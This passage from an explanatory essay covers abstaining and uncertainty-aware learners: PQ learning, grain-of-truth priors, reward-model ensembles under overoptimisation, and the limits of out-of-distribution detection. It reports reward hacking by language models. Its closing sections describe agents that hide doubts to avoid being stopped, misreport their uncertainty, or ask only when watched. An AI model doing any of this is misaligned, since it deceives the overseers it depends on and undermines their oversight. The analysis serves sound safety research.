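2. To abstain at the right moments, the learner has to sort inputs into those it should answer and those it should not.
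3. The rule it uses for this sorting also comes from training data, or from a designer who had familiar cases in mind.
4. An unusual case can therefore mislead the rule for abstaining, just as it can mislead the rule for answering.

A second detector that checks the first has the same weakness. CoinRun seems to be an example, because the agent's internal features apparently left out the coin, so a detector using those features had no information about it. If the objection is right, asking a learner to recognise its uncertainty is at least as demanding as asking it for the right answer.

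### Why noticing can be easier than answering

The fourth step is true, but it doesn't follow that the two tasks are equally hard. A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and false alarms usually do much less harm. Its designer can therefore make it sensitive enough to miss very little. A classifier that must output "tank" or "no tank" has no such setting, because either answer may be the harmful one.

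Learning theory supports this reply. *Learning When to Stop* points out that a guarantee for every possible test distribution requires either assumptions about structure or allowing the learner to abstain on some inputs. PQ learners are allowed to abstain, so under the assumptions of the theorems about them, they can identify when to do so even where they could not determine the answer.

A learner can also be too cautious to be useful. Earlier TDS learners could reject a whole test set because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents one that tolerates a moderate shift, about as large as its permitted error rate. The learner looks for regions where nearly all the test inputs are outliers and removes only those.

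A second reply is that the right hypothesis has to be on the learner's list, but not at the top. Suppose a tank classifier gives the rule "bright" a probability of 97 per cent, "contains a tank" 2 per cent and other rules 1 per cent. If it must answer, it will go by brightness and miss a tank on a cloudy day. If it abstains whenever a rule with a probability of at least 1 per cent gives a different answer from the most probable rule, it will abstain in that case, even though it favours the wrong rule by almost fifty to one.

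Paul Christiano makes a related argument in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*. Whenever a Bayesian learner predicts worse than the true hypothesis would, the probability of the true hypothesis rises, which limits the total number of mistakes. With exact labels and a weighted majority vote, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining probability, so the learner makes at most five mistakes if the true rule starts at 2 per cent.

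That limit counts only mistakes the learner finds out about. Christiano points out that if people review a random 1 per cent of the learner's decisions, it makes about 100 bad decisions for each one it finds out about, so five counted mistakes mean about 500 bad decisions. If the learner stops learning on release, the number of bad decisions has no limit.

His example is a system that reports whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. A checker splits the range in two, tests whether the system's answers for the halves are consistent with its answer for the whole, then picks one half at random and repeats the process until a single number is left, which a person checks. If the system wrongly counts 1 as prime, its answer for the full range is always wrong, but the check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts on average.

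### When the truth is not on the list

Both replies can fail if no hypothesis in the class is right. The learner of whole-number thresholds had seen 30 labelled "no" and 50 labelled "yes", and all 20 of its remaining hypotheses labelled 4,000 "yes". Suppose the numbers are drug doses, and the correct label is "yes" only from 40 to 1,000 because larger doses are poisonous. The learner then recommends a dose of 4,000, because its hypotheses all agree. In the KWIK game it sees the correct label only after it abstains, so it would repeat this mistake forever.

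If the class also included intervals, the learner would abstain on 4,000. But it would abstain much more often, and the true rule might be more complicated than an interval. In the talk that MIRI published, Jessica Taylor said that the actual universe won't be in a learner's hypothesis class, because the learner's hypotheses have to fit in its head.

Taylor was working on a condition that expresses how wrong a learner's starting beliefs may be. Let Q(f) be the probability the learner gives to rule f before it sees any data, and let P(f) be the probability under an unknown "true" prior. The grain-of-truth condition is that, for every rule f,

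Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The learner's beliefs, Q, may underrate a rule relative to the correct beliefs, P, but by no more than a factor of k. Subtracting P/k from Q therefore never leaves a negative number, so Q is a mixture that contains P with weight 1/k, although the learner doesn't know which component is P.

The condition also shows how cautious a learner with a poor prior must be. If we add up the inequality over all the rules under which an action would be disastrous, we find that the true risk is at most k times the learner's estimate. If k is 1,000 and the true risk must stay below 1 per cent, the learner has to refuse any first action whose risk it estimates at 0.001 per cent or more. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a learner could do fairly well under this condition and still avoid catastrophes, at least in some settings.

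The grain-of-truth condition still requires realizability, but as a matter of degree. If Q gives a rule zero probability and P does not, no value of k is large enough. Since P is unknown, nobody can check k directly. A designer could spread Q over as many rules as possible, but Christiano points out that some hypotheses make the same predictions as the true one in almost all cases, such as the hypothesis that the world is a simulation that will soon end. Ordinary evidence hardly changes the odds between such a hypothesis and the truth, so if it starts out almost as likely as the truth, it remains almost as likely.

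### How a small misfit grows

One might hope that a class of rules that is only slightly wrong would weaken the guarantees only slightly. For PQ learning, the damage can be much greater. Klivans and colleagues measure the misfit by

λ = min over f in the class of [error of f in training + error of f in use].

λ is small if one rule does well in both the familiar and the new setting. The learner can't calculate λ because it has no labels from the new setting. Klivans and colleagues state that a learner that may reject at most a fraction η of familiar inputs can't guarantee an error rate below the order of λ/η on new inputs, however much data or computing time it has.

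The result follows from a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues. Suppose a machine produces numbered fault codes, and the learner assumes that exactly one code is dangerous. Each of 100 rare codes appears in one training record in 10,000, and one common code appears in the other 99 per cent of records. The records mark every code "harmless", but they are wrong about one rare code. After a change in conditions, the machine produces only the rare codes, all equally often.

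| What the learner does with the 100 rare codes | Familiar inputs it rejects | Errors in use |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on all of them | 1% | 0% |
| Calls them all harmless | 0% | 1% |
| Calls them all dangerous | 0% | 99% |

A rule that singled out the dangerous code would contradict only 0.01 per cent of the training records and make no errors in use, so λ is 0.01 per cent. But no learner can get the expected sum of its rejections and errors below 1 per cent, which is a hundred times λ. More records would not help, because every record labels its code harmless.

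With the same λ, and ignoring constants, the general limit gives these figures:

| Familiar inputs the learner may reject (η) | Error rate it may be unable to avoid (λ/η) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, can come fairly close to this limit, but only if its designer specifies how often the best rule contradicts the training labels. Normally it excludes any rival rule that contradicts even one label. If the best rule contradicts 0.01 per cent of the labels and there are plenty of examples, it should instead treat each contradiction as about 35 times as bad as losing one disagreement in the test set. The designer can't work out this rate from the fault records, because they are perfectly consistent with the learner's assumption, so the objection is right that the designer has to know how wrong the learner might be.

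### When all the judges make the same mistake

Neural networks usually rely on a small ensemble instead of a full list of hypotheses, so the right rule can be missing from the ensemble even if the network could have learned it. Reward models are a well-studied example. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to score a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its responses. Searching for high scores leads to responses unlike the ones people compared and favours those the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the scores keep rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

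Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger model stood in for the human judges. The researchers compared the average score with two more cautious measures, the lowest score and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. These invented scores show how the measures work:

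| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploits an error in one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Exploits an error in all five | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The cautious measures reject the second response, but every measure prefers the third to the decent one.

Coste and colleagues found that neither cautious measure led to overoptimisation when they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, even after they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. With the flipped labels, final quality was up to about 75 per cent higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original language model, but a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably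 reduced quality.

A Google study soon reported less encouraging results. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch and turned each into five reward models, making 25 for each task and model size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

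This diversity helped on a summarisation task. Summaries produced using the largest single reward models beat the original model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining.

Even the more diverse ensembles shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that training amplified because all the members rewarded them. An assistant began to write about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

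Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles of reward models tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data. Training can push a language model into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors. The deep ensembles that classified strange blends of handwritten digits had a similar weakness.

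These reward models were small by current standards, but the problem has persisted. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that learned to solve school mathematics problems from the judgements of several evaluators. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that disagreement alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose five judges all score lists two points higher. Either lists are two points better, or all the judges overrate them by two points, and the scores are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers, or further assumptions about the errors.

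Their analysis also shows why adding judges has limited value. If each of J judges makes an error with a shared part c and an independent part u, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 4, going from 5 judges to 100 reduces the variance of the average's error from 1.8 to 1.04, and no number of judges can bring it below 1.

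Choosing from more responses makes the remaining error more harmful. If errors are normally distributed with variance v, and we ignore any fixed bias on a prompt, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average. With 100 judges, this limit is about 2.2 points for 10 responses and 4.4 points for 10,000.

### Limits on detecting novelty

Out-of-distribution detection flags unfamiliar inputs without comparing hypotheses. It would catch the dose of 4,000, but it can't be learned in every setting. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends work from 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a condition that must hold for a learner to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, and several theorems about settings where this is impossible.

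Overlap between ordinary and novel inputs is one obstacle to telling them apart, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of the inputs the detector receives after training are novel. If the novel inputs are spread evenly from 8 to 10, an input of 9 is probably novel and the detector should flag it. If they are spread evenly from 8 to 108, an input of 9 is probably ordinary and the detector should let it through. The training data are identical in both cases because they contain only ordinary inputs, so no detector can make the best choice in both.

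*A Closer Look* shows that detection may be impossible to learn even when the two kinds of input are kept apart and the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from one distribution to another. In several other cases, allowing that number to vary does make detection learnable.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a related limit for telling whether two samples come from the same source. If there are N possible inputs, a learner may need on the order of √N examples to distinguish two identical sources from two that never produce the same input, because every new input looks equally new until some inputs recur. For a trillion possible inputs, that means about a million examples, and there are far more possible photographs than that.

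These theorems cover every distribution in a broad collection, but real inputs have more structure. Fang and colleagues find that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and they identify practical settings in which detection is learnable. A detector still needs a suitable assumption about how novel inputs differ from ordinary ones.

An ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs between the known classes, including regions far from any training example. *Open-Category Classification*, a proposal posted online in 2018, adds a penalty for the volume the known classes occupy to the usual penalties for errors and complexity. The classifier should then draw a small, simple region around each class and label everything else "unknown".

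If the drug learner had seen "yes" at 50, 60 and 75, such a classifier might answer "yes" from about 45 to 80 and "unknown" for 4,000. It would also answer "unknown" for some good doses until it had seen more examples. The penalty has to be balanced against the others, since a classifier could avoid it completely by answering "unknown" every time.

This makes caution the default far from the examples, but "far" depends on how the system represents its inputs. Measuring volume directly is impractical for images, so the proposal would first compress each image into a shorter list of numbers. An earlier version, *Ambiguity Detection*, warned that this assumes the compressed form represents unseen data adequately, which may be the assumption the method was meant to avoid. The later version no longer treats this objection as decisive, on the grounds that the compressed form still gives a good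 estimate of the volumes. But it also requires the compressed form to have enough dimensions to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the known classes. If the compression discards what is new about an input, as the CoinRun agent's features seem to have done with the coin, the system will place that input among the familiar ones.

### Would a capable system ask?

Christiano commented on Arbital that the real question is whether a reasoner would be motivated to ask, which suggests another answer to the objection. A system that can predict what people would say about two rival classifications can tell from its general knowledge of people that the instructions left something open, so it doesn't need a special detector for ambiguity. Christiano favoured building systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when to ask for clarification.

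Later evidence from language models partly supports this view. The agent that noticed two Bitcoin addresses in a note asked about them only when its instructions told it to stop in unclear cases, and some reasoning models made up details they had just described as missing. Better detection would not have helped in these cases, because the models had already noticed the problem.

Christiano's reply works less well if the system never identifies the second classification. A model that has identified only brightness can't predict what people would say about the choice between brightness and tanks. General knowledge makes such gaps rarer, but a capable model could still miss the same possibilities as its users, or wrongly predict what they want in a situation nobody has discussed.

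A system's willingness to ask also depends on its aims. Rob, the robot that was unsure about lava, had a reason to ask Alice what she wanted, because its reward depended on her answer. A robot that cared only about reaching the target quickly would cross the lava whatever she said, so it would gain nothing by asking. If it expected her to stop it, it would have a reason to hide its doubts about what she wanted.

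Plaut, who argues for training agents to ask for help, concedes that an agent with aims of its own would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He wants his approach used during training to keep agents uncertain about their objective, so that they have a reason to ask, rather than after release to catch agents that misreport. This could work, but an agent that always asks during training may have learned to ask whenever it is unsure or only when it expects people to check, and its behaviour in training wouldn't show which.
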